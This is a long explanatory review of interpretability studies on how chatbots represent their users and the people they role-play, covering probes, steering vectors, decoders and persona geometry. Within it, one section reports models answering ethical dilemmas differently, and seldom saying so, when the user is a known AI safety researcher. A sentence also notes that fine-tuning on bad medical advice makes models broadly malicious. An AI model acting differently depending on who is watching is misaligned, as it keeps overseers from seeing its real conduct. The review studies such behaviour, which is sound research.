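Base models sometimes wander off the subject, and in a long conversation they can lose track of what the speaker wants. Kang and colleagues therefore had a base model write several candidate replies and an assistant model choose among them without editing. This combination achieved the best overall balance of accuracy and diversity.

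A better model of human behaviour in general isn't necessarily a better model of an individual. Binz and colleagues also added participants' age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers to the prompt when available. This changed the fit by −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations and didn't clearly help base or assistant models. It made little difference even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

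That result doesn't mean that all personal information is useless. Psych-201 transcripts cover whole experimental sessions, so a participant's earlier responses may already reveal more about her next choice than her age or education would. A few background facts are also far less informative than the two-hour interviews that helped Claude Opus 5.5 on the General Social Survey. Claude's success on that survey shows that an assistant model can make good use of personal data. Neither Binz and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues compared Claude with its own base model, and the models they tested were much smaller than the strongest models of December 2026.

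### What training on human choices adds

Further training on human behaviour can also make a model more human-like. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on some of the experiments in Psych-201. On tasks it was not trained on, its fit to people's responses improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, about twice as much as assistant training typically reduces it.

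The benefit for individuals is less clear. Centaur might have become better at using a person's earlier choices to predict the next one, or it might have learned how people generally behave in experiments, such as how often they repeat a choice that was just rewarded. The improvement in overall fit that Binz and colleagues report does not distinguish between these possibilities. Giving Centaur another participant's earlier choices would help distinguish them, because its advantage should shrink if it depends on having the right person's choices.

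Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model provides better evidence about individuals. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the General Social Survey by about six percentage points, and the version with demographics alone did far worse. The fine-tuned model also corrected more of the distortions in how answers vary and fit together, closing a median of 69.3% of the gap between demographic twins and people across eight measures, compared with 53.5% for the best prompted twins.

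But because this model had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, it didn't have to connect a person's experiences to an unfamiliar choice. If hundreds of other people had answered a question about free hospital equipment, the model could learn that those who distrust drug manufacturers tend to say no, and apply this to the nurse. To predict her answer to a question nobody had answered, the model would have to connect her experiences to the choice without using other people's answers.

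## What chatbots represent about the person they are talking to

If a model did connect the nurse's experience on the ward with an unfamiliar decision, the connection should leave some trace in its activations. Most research on activations has looked for what a chatbot infers about its user, which is simpler. For example, someone who asks about the state pension and a stiff hip may get advice that suits a woman of 70, even though she hasn't given her age. The chatbot's user model is whatever it represents internally about her. Researchers often call the contents of a user model beliefs, but the word need only mean that the chatbot's answers depend on them.

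### How probes and steering work

To train a probe for age, researchers need conversations with users whose ages they already know. They run each conversation through the chatbot and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because by then the network has combined information from the whole text. The probe then learns a weight for each number in the list. For a question with two answers, such as whether the user is over 60, it calculates a probability:

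$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The product *w · h* is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there are only three activations (0.8, 0.3 and −0.4), with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and that *b* is zero. Then *w · h + b* is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, so the probe gives a probability of 75% that the user is over 60.

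The weights also define a direction, and steering adds a multiple of it to the activations. Subtracting half of each weight changes the activations to −0.2, 0.8 and −0.65, and the probe's probability falls to 18%. Because the probability is calculated from the same weights, it would fall even if the chatbot never used this direction. Evidence that the chatbot does use it would be a change in what it writes, for example if it stopped recommending holidays for pensioners.

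If the reply differs after the edit, the edit may have changed the chatbot's assumption about the user, or it may have introduced old age as a topic, which would make the chatbot mention pensions to anyone.

### What the words already give away

In 2024, Chen, Wu and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The training data were conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users with a given attribute. Much later work builds on this experiment, which the same researchers extended to several open chatbots in *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025).

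The most accurate probes read the activations after a prompt about the user and were right 94–98% of the time. A second set, which the team used for steering, read the activations at the end of the user's message and were right 91–96% of the time. Steering changed both the style and content of the chatbot's replies. The team also built a dashboard that showed people what the chatbot had inferred about them and let them change it.

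In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg checked how much of the probes' accuracy could be achieved from the text alone, without a language model. Garg trained a simple classifier on the same conversations, using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short character sequences.

| Attribute | Chance | Most accurate probe | Steering probe | Words of the whole conversation | User's words only |
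|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% | 95% |

A classifier that counted words identified users' attributes about as well as probes that read activations. The role-played users' wording revealed their attributes, and activations carry information about wording, so a probe could score 98% by detecting those words. Some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to 76–90% for the three attributes with data from both.

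The probes' scores therefore don't show whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. A probe would also score 98% on a chatbot with an excellent one.

Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the remaining room for improvement it captures:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{text floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{text floor}}$$

The text floor is the accuracy that simple features of the wording, such as word counts, give, and the ceiling is the best accuracy anyone could reach with the full conversation. The score is the fraction of the gap between them that a probe closes. If the floor is 90%, the ceiling is 98%, and the probe is right 92% of the time, the score is (0.92 − 0.90)/(0.98 − 0.90), or 0.25.

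When the floor is this high, small errors change the score a lot. The score would be 0.40 with a floor of 88% and 0.14 with a floor of 91%. The ceiling for the role-played conversations is unknown. If it is set to 100%, the most accurate probes score between −0.24 and 0.27. Garg considers these scores too unstable to interpret and prefers to compare the accuracies directly.

Stronger evidence would come from testing a probe on material unlike its training data, as Garg did when re-examining probes that detect whether a statement is true. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers were right 97% of the time about translations from Spanish, while a classifier using only wording was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Researchers might test user models similarly by training a probe on users who reveal their age through the music they like, then testing it on users who reveal it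 through their medical complaints. Few of the same words would indicate age in both groups, so to succeed the probe would have to detect something that the two kinds of clue have in common.

The same doubt applies to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* (2025), a small study of Llama-3.2-3B that also trained its probes on synthetic conversations. When a user of a different age took over without warning, the probe's reading changed to the new age group within two turns on average. A good user model would update quickly, but so would a probe that only detected words associated with each age group, for example if the topic changed from dinosaurs to project deadlines. When asked directly for the user's age group, the model usually answered "child". Steering it towards the correct group made its answers more accurate, but steering supplies the correct answer, so this doesn't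 show that the model already had it.

### Tracing a hint to a recommendation

The text-floor criticism applies to reading a user model, but it is weaker against experiments that change the activations and observe the chatbot's behaviour. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, ran such an experiment on five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of short dialogues. The dialogues in each set covered the same topics, but in some the user hinted at race, gender or age without naming the group, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or a playground game. Every dialogue ended with a request for five films.

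Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, but hints that the user was white did not significantly change any model's recommendations. This may be because the models' usual recommendations already matched those they associate with white users.

Yan and colleagues then subtracted the activations for the neutral dialogue from those for the version with hints. Larger differences correlated with larger changes in the recommended films, at up to 0.87. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any change in the films had to come from a change in the activations.

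They learned more by removing the difference. Averaging it over many dialogues keeps what the various hints have in common and cancels out most of the particular details. If *d* is the resulting direction, scaled to a length of 1, the edit is:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

This edit subtracts the activations' component along *d* and leaves the rest unchanged. In the three smaller models, it reduced the influence of the hints, often more than an instruction to ignore demographics did. The instruction sometimes increased stereotyping. The edit barely changed the models' performance on general benchmarks.

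The edit was less precise when a user hinted at two attributes. It could remove the influence of one while preserving the other only for some models and attributes. The two hints' effects on the activations roughly added up, but the films changed 28–38% less than the sum of the changes each hint caused alone, possibly because a list of five films doesn't have room for both. In Llama-3-8B, replacing hints of a white user with hints of a Black user raised the share of films associated with race by 26 percentage points when the other hints suggested a woman, but by only 10 points when they suggested a man. The model therefore didn't treat race and gender as independent labels, although few such interactions were statistically reliable.

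These experiments show that hints about a group influence recommendations through a direction that researchers can find and remove. They don't fully settle whether that direction represents a belief about the user or a cultural topic the user raised.

### Transluce's decoder

A probe detects only the attribute it was trained to detect. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead trained a language model to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, an AI research organisation, used this method in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* to study what models represent about their users.

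Choi and colleagues had to decide what would count as a correct reading of a chatbot's user model, its internal representation of the person it is talking to. If the chatbot wrongly assumes that a man is a woman, the correct reading is "woman". They therefore infer the chatbot's assumption from its behaviour and call this assumption a revealed belief. For example, they might ask the chatbot where to renew a driving licence. If it names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. They use a separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge which assumption each reply contains.

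They trained the decoder in five steps:

1. They collected 80 attributes, with hints about each (such as the user having two children) and questions whose best answer depends on the attribute.
2. They gave Llama-3.1 a hint followed by a question, and kept the pair only if the reply reflected the hint more than a reply without it would. This left about 79,000 examples for the version with 8 billion weights and 110,000 for the version with 70 billion.
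3. They saved the activations from the question but not from the hint.
4. Two other models wrote questions and answers about the attribute, such as how often the user exercises.
5. A copy of Llama received the saved activations in place of a row of question marks, followed by one of these questions, and learned to give the answer.

The third step partly addresses the problem Garg later raised. A question about daily calories contains no information about how often the user exercises, so the decoder can get this only from what the network has carried forward from the hint. However, the network might carry forward the words of the hint rather than a conclusion about the user.

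Choi and colleagues also tested the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real conversations between chatbots and people who had filled in a demographic survey. With the smaller Llama, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time, so it reflected what Llama assumed more closely than the user's real gender. A linear probe trained on the users' real genders matched that belief less often. With the larger Llama, the decoder was right 47% of the time, compared with at most 26% when they asked directly.

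Gender was the only attribute for which revealed beliefs could be measured reliably in these real conversations. Most follow-up requests produced a default answer regardless of the user. For instance, when asked to write a story about the user, Llama nearly always made the main character female.

The decoder began as a copy of Llama, so its agreement with Llama's mistakes isn't conclusive. It might recover the user's words from the activations and then draw the same wrong conclusion itself. Choi and colleagues therefore also edited the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland, and then put the edited activations back into Llama.

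Llama's answers usually changed to match the decoder's when the decoder read every layer. When the decoder read only a single middle layer, its answer changed but Llama's behaviour changed much less. The two decoders were about equally good at reading user attributes, so accurate reading did not guarantee control over Llama's behaviour.

In another test, Choi and colleagues used a separate method to find small groups of neurons that influenced which country Llama assigned to a user. They found 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Increasing the activity of the French group made Llama more likely to give France as the user's country, and both decoders' readings also rose. The decoders had never trained on such edits, so this is some of the best evidence that they read information Llama uses.

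It can still be hard to tell what a decoder's answer depends on. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Transluce, describes a method that passes the activations through a short list of concepts before the decoder answers, so that researchers can inspect those concepts.

### Belief Self-Distillation

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) use one compact representation for both reading and editing. They start with two identical copies of a chatbot and keep the weights of both fixed. They give a conversation to one copy, the teacher, but not to the other, the student.

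The method works as follows:

1. The chatbot answers multiple-choice questions about the user of a real conversation. They cover 13 attributes, including gender, income, emotional state and trust in AI. The researchers record the probability of each answer, averaged over several versions of the question with the options in different positions.
2. A matrix *A* compresses the teacher's activations at the end of the conversation from 4,096 numbers to 128. These 128 numbers are the user vector.
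3. The student receives one of the questions. A second matrix, *B*, converts the user vector back into a list of 4,096 numbers, which the researchers add to the student's activations.
4. Training adjusts *A* and *B* until the student's probabilities match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

Since the student never sees the conversation, anything it learns about this particular user must come through the 128 numbers. Training minimises the following loss:

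$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BSD}} = \mathbb{E}_{c,a}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(b_a(c)\,\|\,\hat{b}_a(c)\big)\Big]$$

Here *b* is the recorded set of probabilities for attribute *a* in conversation *c*, and *b̂* is the student's. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over conversations and attributes. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. If the teacher's side gives 80% to "male" and 20% to "female" while the student gives 50% to each, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

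Probes could read the chatbot's beliefs from the user vector almost as well as from the full activations. To edit a belief about gender, the researchers subtracted the average vector for users the chatbot assumed to be men from the average for assumed women, then added the difference through *B*. They did the same for 86 pairs of values, with 50 test cases each. In Llama-3.1-8B, this produced the target answer 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering, which uses the same kind of difference between full activations, and 13% for random directions of the same size. The advantage over ordinary steering was smaller in the other two models, at 23 percentage points for OLMo-3-7B and 13 for Qwen3-8B.

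The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because *B* was trained to change answers to exactly this kind of multiple-choice question. The evidence from freer writing consists of examples, such as a different protagonist in a story or a different film recommendation. These suggest that the edit affects more than multiple-choice answers about the user, but they don't measure how often it does.

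Changing one attribute in Llama also altered its answers about the other 12 in 37% of cases on average. Some of these changes are reasonable, since a user who turns out to be wealthy is also more likely to have gone to university. But changes this frequent would make it difficult to edit only one opinion of a particular person, such as the nurse's distrust of drug manufacturers.

Holmov and colleagues also found that a chatbot's belief about a user's intentions influences whether it refuses a request.

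Their method relies on real conversations, and a comparison with constructed prompts supports that choice. They wrote sentences that stated or strongly suggested an attribute, added them to ordinary requests, and trained probes on the resulting activations. They then tested those probes on natural conversations, counting an answer as correct if it matched what the chatbot itself had inferred about the user. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over categories.

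| Training data for the probe | Tested on added cues | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Cues added by the researchers | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Beliefs inferred from natural conversations | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The other two models showed a similar pattern. A probe that is almost perfect on artificial conversations with planted cues can therefore be poor at reading what a chatbot infers from ordinary conversation. The probe may have learned to recognise the cues, or chatbots may represent a stated attribute differently from one they have inferred.

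### Reading user models in Claude

All the decoders and probes described so far were tested on fairly small or old open models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. A better reconstruction means that the description preserved more of the activation's content. This method doesn't require a prepared list of user attributes, but the descriptions often mentioned a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it.

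An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed this to champagne. The researchers used the descriptions to find faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. These examples led the model to represent the user this way, and the representation affected its reply although the model never stated it.

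These descriptions can also contain false details, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they usually still get the theme right. For example, one named a king whom the text never mentioned but who belonged to the dynasty it discussed. The descriptions are therefore more useful for finding a broad belief about the person, such as that they are a native speaker of Russian, than for finding what distinguishes one Russian speaker from another.

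### Kinds of people and one person

Experiments that edit activations show that chatbots represent their users and that these representations affect what the chatbots write. The representations are of kinds of people, such as women, children, residents of France or people on low incomes. Even the 13 attributes in Belief Self-Distillation are broad categories. They allow about 2.8 million combinations, but two retired nurses of the same age, income and politics could match on all 13 and hold opposite views on a vaccine mandate. The training does not reward encoding such differences in the user vector.

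Most of a typical user's vector is common to all users. Across the three models, its cosine similarity with the average vector was about 0.9. Squaring this gives 0.81, so around 80% of the vector's squared length is shared and only about 20% varies between users. The shared part corresponds to a default user, whom the models represent as male, European, middle-income, without strong political views and meaning no harm, though they assign high confidence only to the last of these.

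The remaining 20% still seems to consist largely of general categories. Holmov and colleagues found that the three models, trained by different organisations, arranged users in similar ways. After rotating one model's vectors to line up with another's, they could transfer a belief about a user in 53–54% of the cases where the two models had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. Models might well learn the same broad categories from similar training text, but they would be much less likely to form the same detailed picture of a stranger from one conversation.

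Researchers could look for a representation of an individual by swapping activations between users who match on every broad attribute but hold different opinions, then checking whether the predicted answers to new questions change accordingly. None of these studies of user models has done this.

There is some evidence that chatbots respond differently to specific people when they know who the user is. A chatbot may learn this from an account's email address, or work it out from the user's prose. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude the names, email addresses and jobs of 280 users, then set it tasks in which the user's identity should not matter. In one task, Claude chose how to act in an ethical dilemma and estimated how likely it was to follow through. When the user was a well-known figure in AI, this estimate was on average 1.4 percentage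 points lower than with ordinary users. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, it was 5.0 points lower.

The study also included invented users who worked at the same organisations as the famous ones. Claude's behaviour changed in the same direction for them, but less than it did for the famous users, so the employer couldn't account for the whole effect. In a comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence when the user was Askell than when it was an ordinary person. Claude Sonnet mentioned recognising the user in under 1% of trials in the main experiment. In the 24-model comparison, the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3% of their written reasoning, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63%.

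This is a swap control for the name, and it shows that models can treat a particular person differently from an unknown colleague. But the people named are well known, and a slight loss of confidence requires very little knowledge of how any of them thinks. Zhong and colleagues measured only behaviour, so the name might have activated a detailed representation of Askell or just the idea of a prominent AI safety researcher.

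## What changes inside a model when it imitates a person

A chatbot that recognises Amanda Askell still answers as itself. If a user asks it to answer as her, its weights stay the same, so any change in its answers must come from its activations. Earlier tokens, such as a description of her in the prompt, can affect these activations through many channels. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that Llama 3 70B has 64,000 such channels, each carrying 128 numbers, when it processes the token at position 101. Researchers have looked for the effects of imitation by checking which statements a model represents as true while it plays someone, fitting directions in its activation space to one person's writing, and measuring how far a role moves the activations from the chatbot's default character.

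### What a model represents as true while it plays Darwin

In 1882, Charles Darwin would have agreed that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether, and a model playing Darwin will say so too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether the model also comes to represent the claim as true.

One study trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements to find a direction in the activations that separates the two. Llama 3.3 70B then played 15 characters, of whom ten were real people, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five were generic, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a difference between them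 can't come from their truth. If playing Darwin raises the probe's truth score for the claim that light travels through an aether, but not for the claim that barnacles are plants, the role has caused the difference.

Sturgeon and colleagues created the roles in several ways, including a prompt describing the character and fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. After fine-tuning, the models' answers gave the character's identity as their own 98% of the time. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, this fine-tuning raised the scores of falsehoods the character believes by only 0.05. Other training can have a much larger effect. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama on bad medical advice, which tends to make models malicious in general, the scores of false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible rose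 by 0.28.

The paper also reports a gap of 0.93 between the changes in scores for believed and rejected falsehoods. This figure is in raw probe units, which have no fixed range, so it can't be compared directly with 0.05. On scales from 0 to 1, the gap was about 0.08 at one layer and −0.03 at another, where the researchers used a probe retrained on the fine-tuned model. With the original probe, role-play lowered the scores of all kinds of statement, including simple true ones. The scores of believed falsehoods fell least, so a positive gap doesn't mean that those falsehoods came to look true.

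One reading of these results is that the model tracks what the character would accept. A separate probe distinguished falsehoods that people of the period believed from ones they rejected with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The model therefore seems to represent these beliefs separately from what is true. As with probes for user attributes, some of the probe's accuracy may come from wording, because a superseded theory probably reads differently from an invented mistake.

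The other reading is that the model is only acting. It could still imitate well, just as a historian can predict Darwin's opinion of the aether without sharing it. But a good imitator must keep its own knowledge out of the performance, and the fine-tuned models often failed to. Sturgeon and colleagues had them state a claim in character, then asked whether they were sure and said that many experts disagreed. The models defended 64.9% of the character's beliefs that are still accepted today, but only 14.2% of those now known to be false. Darwin couldn't have known which of his beliefs science would later overturn, so a faithful imitation would defend both kinds about equally, unless he held the false ones less firmly. The models often backed down while still speaking as the character, so modern knowledge was influencing what "Darwin" said.

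More thorough training made the model play its role more consistently. In Open Character Training, the model learns to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones, then trains on descriptions of itself written as the character. Llama then defended 62% of the believed falsehoods, and their score rose by 0.12. It also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. How much a role changes what a model represents as true therefore depends on the training, and the usual methods change it very little.

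### Darwin or any Victorian

Millions of Darwin's contemporaries would also have accepted the aether, so the generic characters help to show whether the effect concerns a person or a period. The table pairs some of the real people with similar generic characters and gives the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods, in raw probe units, after Llama had read 32 questions and answers about the character's life.

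| Real person | Gap | Generic character | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thucydides | 1.14 | Athenian chronicler | 1.12 |
| Ibn al-Haytham | 1.16 | Abbasid philosopher | 1.05 |
| Niccolò Machiavelli | 0.95 | Renaissance adviser | 0.45 |
| Nikola Tesla | 1.06 | 1930s radio engineer | 1.24 |

In Llama, the average gap was 0.90 for all ten real people and 0.82 for the five generic characters. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the gap was 1.10 for the real people and larger, at 1.33, for the generic characters. Neither model showed a clear difference between real people and generic characters. The Llama figures are also less reliable than they look, because they come from layer 30, where the probe no longer separated true statements from false ones when they appeared in the chat format.

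As a control, Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the right biography with a random mixture of facts about the other 14 characters, and Llama's average gap fell only from 0.88 to 0.67. Encyclopedia facts about unrelated subjects still produced a gap of about 0.35. In Qwen, only the right biography produced a positive gap, which is better evidence that the details mattered. But the right biography comes from a single period, while the mixture ranges from ancient Athens to Richard Nixon. Swapping Darwin's life for that of another Victorian naturalist would be a fairer test.

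About half of Darwin's 120 statements were general misconceptions of his time, which makes it hard to tell whether the model is representing him in particular. A better test would use beliefs that set him apart, such as his proposal that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that carry inheritance, which few of his contemporaries accepted. If playing Darwin changed that claim's score and playing a generic Victorian naturalist didn't, the difference would have to come from something the model had learned about Darwin.

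### Vectors for one person's style

Researchers can avoid the problem of shared beliefs by starting from text that only one person wrote. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, calculate a style vector from a person's past writing. Suppose someone has written headlines for many articles. GPT-3.5 writes a neutral headline for each article, and Llama-2-7B-chat then reads both versions. The style vector is the average difference between the activations at the last token of each:

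$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\big]$$

Here *x* is the article, *y* is the person's headline, *ŷ* is the neutral headline, and *h* is the list of activations at a chosen layer. Both headlines describe the same article, so the subtraction should cancel most of the content. To make the model imitate the person, the researchers add a multiple of *s* to the activations at every new token.

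One user in the study liked colons and the words "tips for", and the steered model produced a headline with both. Steering increased the overlap with people's real text by 26% for academic paper titles, but by only 0.2% for abstracts. Subtracting the steering vector instead of adding it made the output less like the person's writing than the unsteered model's output.

The formula compares a person with a chatbot, so the vector also contains whatever human headline writers have in common. A classifier could tell users' texts from GPT-3.5's at every layer, but it could have done so just by recognising AI writing. The vector can be split into two parts:

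$$s_{\text{person}} = \bar{s} + (s_{\text{person}} - \bar{s})$$

The first part, *s̄*, is the average vector over all users, and only the second part differs between users. Steering with another user's vector would show how much the second part contributes, but the main experiments don't include this control.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, come closer to isolating the individual, because part of their method contrasts a person's writing with text the model produces after reading examples from other users. They also criticise ordinary style vectors for retaining the topics a person writes about. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, the tool in Branwen's proposal for measuring knowledge of an author, and its results worsened less when they changed the topics in a user's history. Still, GPT-5 rated how personal the output was at an average of only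 2.0 to 2.2 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.1 for output with no personalisation.

Much of what people write is boilerplate that contains little information about them. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, try to filter this out by measuring how much more probable each word becomes once a model has read the person's other writing:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{word} \mid \text{other writing}, \text{task}) - \log p(\text{word} \mid \text{task})$$

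If the person's history raises the probability of "whilst" from 0.02 to 0.08, Δ is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the probability of "the" stays at 0.3, Δ is zero. A model turns the high-scoring words into a short description, which replaces the person's full history in the calculation of the vector. Because Δ compares the person's history with no history, a word that any kettle reviewer would use could also score highly in a set of kitchen reviews. Comparing the person's history with another reviewer's would remove more of what the two reviewers have in common.

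### Personality Latents

Style vectors come from a simple average. In Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, a search finds the vector that best helps a model predict what a person wrote. Their model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, stays frozen, which means that its weights never change. The method has five steps:

1. Each person in the training set receives a list of 128 random numbers, the latent.
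2. A small network called an adapter converts the latent into 24 vectors and places them before the prompt, where they act like instructions that aren't in words.
3. Training adjusts the latents and the adapter to make each person's real posts more probable.
4. An encoder learns to estimate a person's latent from their posts, so that the method also works for new people.
5. For a new person, 60 further adjustments improve the encoder's estimate. This takes about 30 seconds.

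The adapter could learn to ignore the latents and produce the same helpful instructions for everyone. To prevent this, training adds a penalty whenever a person's own latent doesn't predict their posts sufficiently better than another person's does:

$$\text{penalty} = \max\big(0,\; 0.15 - (L_{\text{other}} - L_{\text{own}})\big)$$

*L* is the model's prediction error on a post. If the error is 3.00 with the right latent and 3.05 with the wrong one, the penalty is 0.10. The penalty falls to zero once the error with the wrong latent is at least 0.15 higher. Training therefore includes a swap control, although a latent could pass it by capturing someone's favourite topics.

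Cho and Cheong tested 360 new people from three collections. Using each person's latent, the model answered 12 interview questions, such as how the person behaves on arriving at a party full of strangers. A separate program, trained on real people's writing, estimated personality from the answers. For the first two collections, the score is the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a random person with a trait above a random person without it (0.5 is guesswork). For the third, the score is the correlation between the program's estimates and people's test results.

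| Latent | Forum users (AUC) | Essay writers (AUC) | Reddit users (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 0.782 | 0.588 | 0.164 |
| Another person's | 0.468 | 0.513 | 0.034 |
| None | 0.556 | 0.487 | −0.006 |
| Best competing method | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.208 |

The forum result is strong, and it depends on using the right person's latent, because it drops to chance with another person's. But the method works much less well on the other two collections, where at least one competing method did slightly better. A correlation of 0.164 explains less than 3% of the variation in personality scores.

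The forum users had reported their own Myers–Briggs types, which consist of four either-or labels such as introvert or extravert. People who display their type on a forum may also write about it, which could make it unusually easy to detect. Cho and Cheong acknowledge that their scoring program may respond partly to topic or vocabulary. They repeated the scoring with two encoders that weren't designed to recognise authors and got AUCs of 0.686 and 0.790, so the result doesn't depend only on an encoder that measures style.

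The latents seem to contain some information that more than one model can use. Cho and Cheong kept them fixed and trained a new adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The AUC on the forum users was 0.592 with a user's own latent and 0.492 with another person's, a barely statistically significant difference. Introversion didn't transfer at all.

A harder test would swap in the latent of someone with the same four Myers–Briggs labels. There are only 16 types, and a latent that contained only a person's type could score perfectly on the forum test. The latents clearly contain much more than that, because none of the ten main dimensions along which they vary correlated significantly with any of the four labels. It is not known what they mostly contain, but training rewards predicting posts, so it is more likely to be subject matter and style than how a person weighs competing considerations.

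### Richer descriptions, smaller distances

Most people who want a chatbot to play someone write a description instead of fitting a vector. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that longer descriptions produced less distinct characters. They began with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added details such as education, decision-making style and personal background. Each persona answered the same questions on topics such as advertising, websites and lifestyle. The researchers averaged the final-layer activations over each persona's answers and measured the distance between every pair of personas.

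In the assistant version of a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, the average distance between personas fell by about 59%, from 14.38 for the simplest personas to 5.90 for the richest. It fell by about 35% in the base version, so assistant training seems to make the effect stronger. Longer prompts don't fully explain the drop, because the distances didn't shrink steadily when the researchers expanded the same facts from a short table to a story of over 2,000 tokens. The choice of facts mattered more, and some combinations kept the personas much further apart than others.

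Smaller distances don't necessarily mean that the model confuses the personas. Two personas that are 14 units apart, with activations that each vary by 7 units from one answer to the next, are no easier to tell apart than two that are 6 units apart and vary by 3. However, there is also some behavioural evidence. In predictions of which marketing emails would get many clicks, personas with only an age and gender were right 70% of the time, compared with 59% for detailed customer profiles written by GPT-5.2.

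But these people were invented, and giving an imaginary customer a hobby and a career goal makes the prompt longer without adding information about who opened the emails. Real interviews do add information, and they made Park and colleagues' digital twins more accurate and less stereotyped. The shrinking distances are therefore a reason to be wary of decorative detail, not evidence that models can't use a long record of a real person. Repeating the measurement on twins built from real interviews would show whether the distances between them shrink too.

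### How far a chatbot leaves its default character

Personas may also end up close together because traces of the chatbot's default character remain in all of them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured where this character lies relative to others. They had three open models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations over each character's answers. Subtracting a reference point, such as the default character's average, from a character's average gives a persona direction.

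Depending on the model, only 4 to 19 dimensions explained 70% of the variation among the characters. The most important dimension ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was at the extreme consultant end of this dimension but nearer the middle of the other main ones. Lu and colleagues then defined the assistant axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average over all the roles.

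Steering along this axis shows that a model can keep much of its default character when given a role. When told it was an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen 3 32B normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but it said it was born in São Paulo when its activations were steered away from the assistant.

Conversations can have a similar effect without steering. Requests for code, editing and practical advice kept the models close to the assistant character. The models moved away from it when users revealed strong emotions, pressed them about their own nature or asked for writing in a specific author's voice. The content of the latest message largely predicted the model's position on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77). Lu and colleagues conclude that assistant training only "loosely tethers" a model to its default character.

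The assistant may still serve as a point of comparison while a model plays someone else. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) had Llama-3.1-70B summarise news articles as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and Shakespeare. The model then read the summaries, either as itself or as one of the characters, and said whether it had written them. As itself, it gave an 89% probability that it had written the librarian's summaries and 5% that it had written the pirate's. The further a character's activations were from the assistant's, the less likely the assistant was to say it had written that character's text (a correlation of −0.88).

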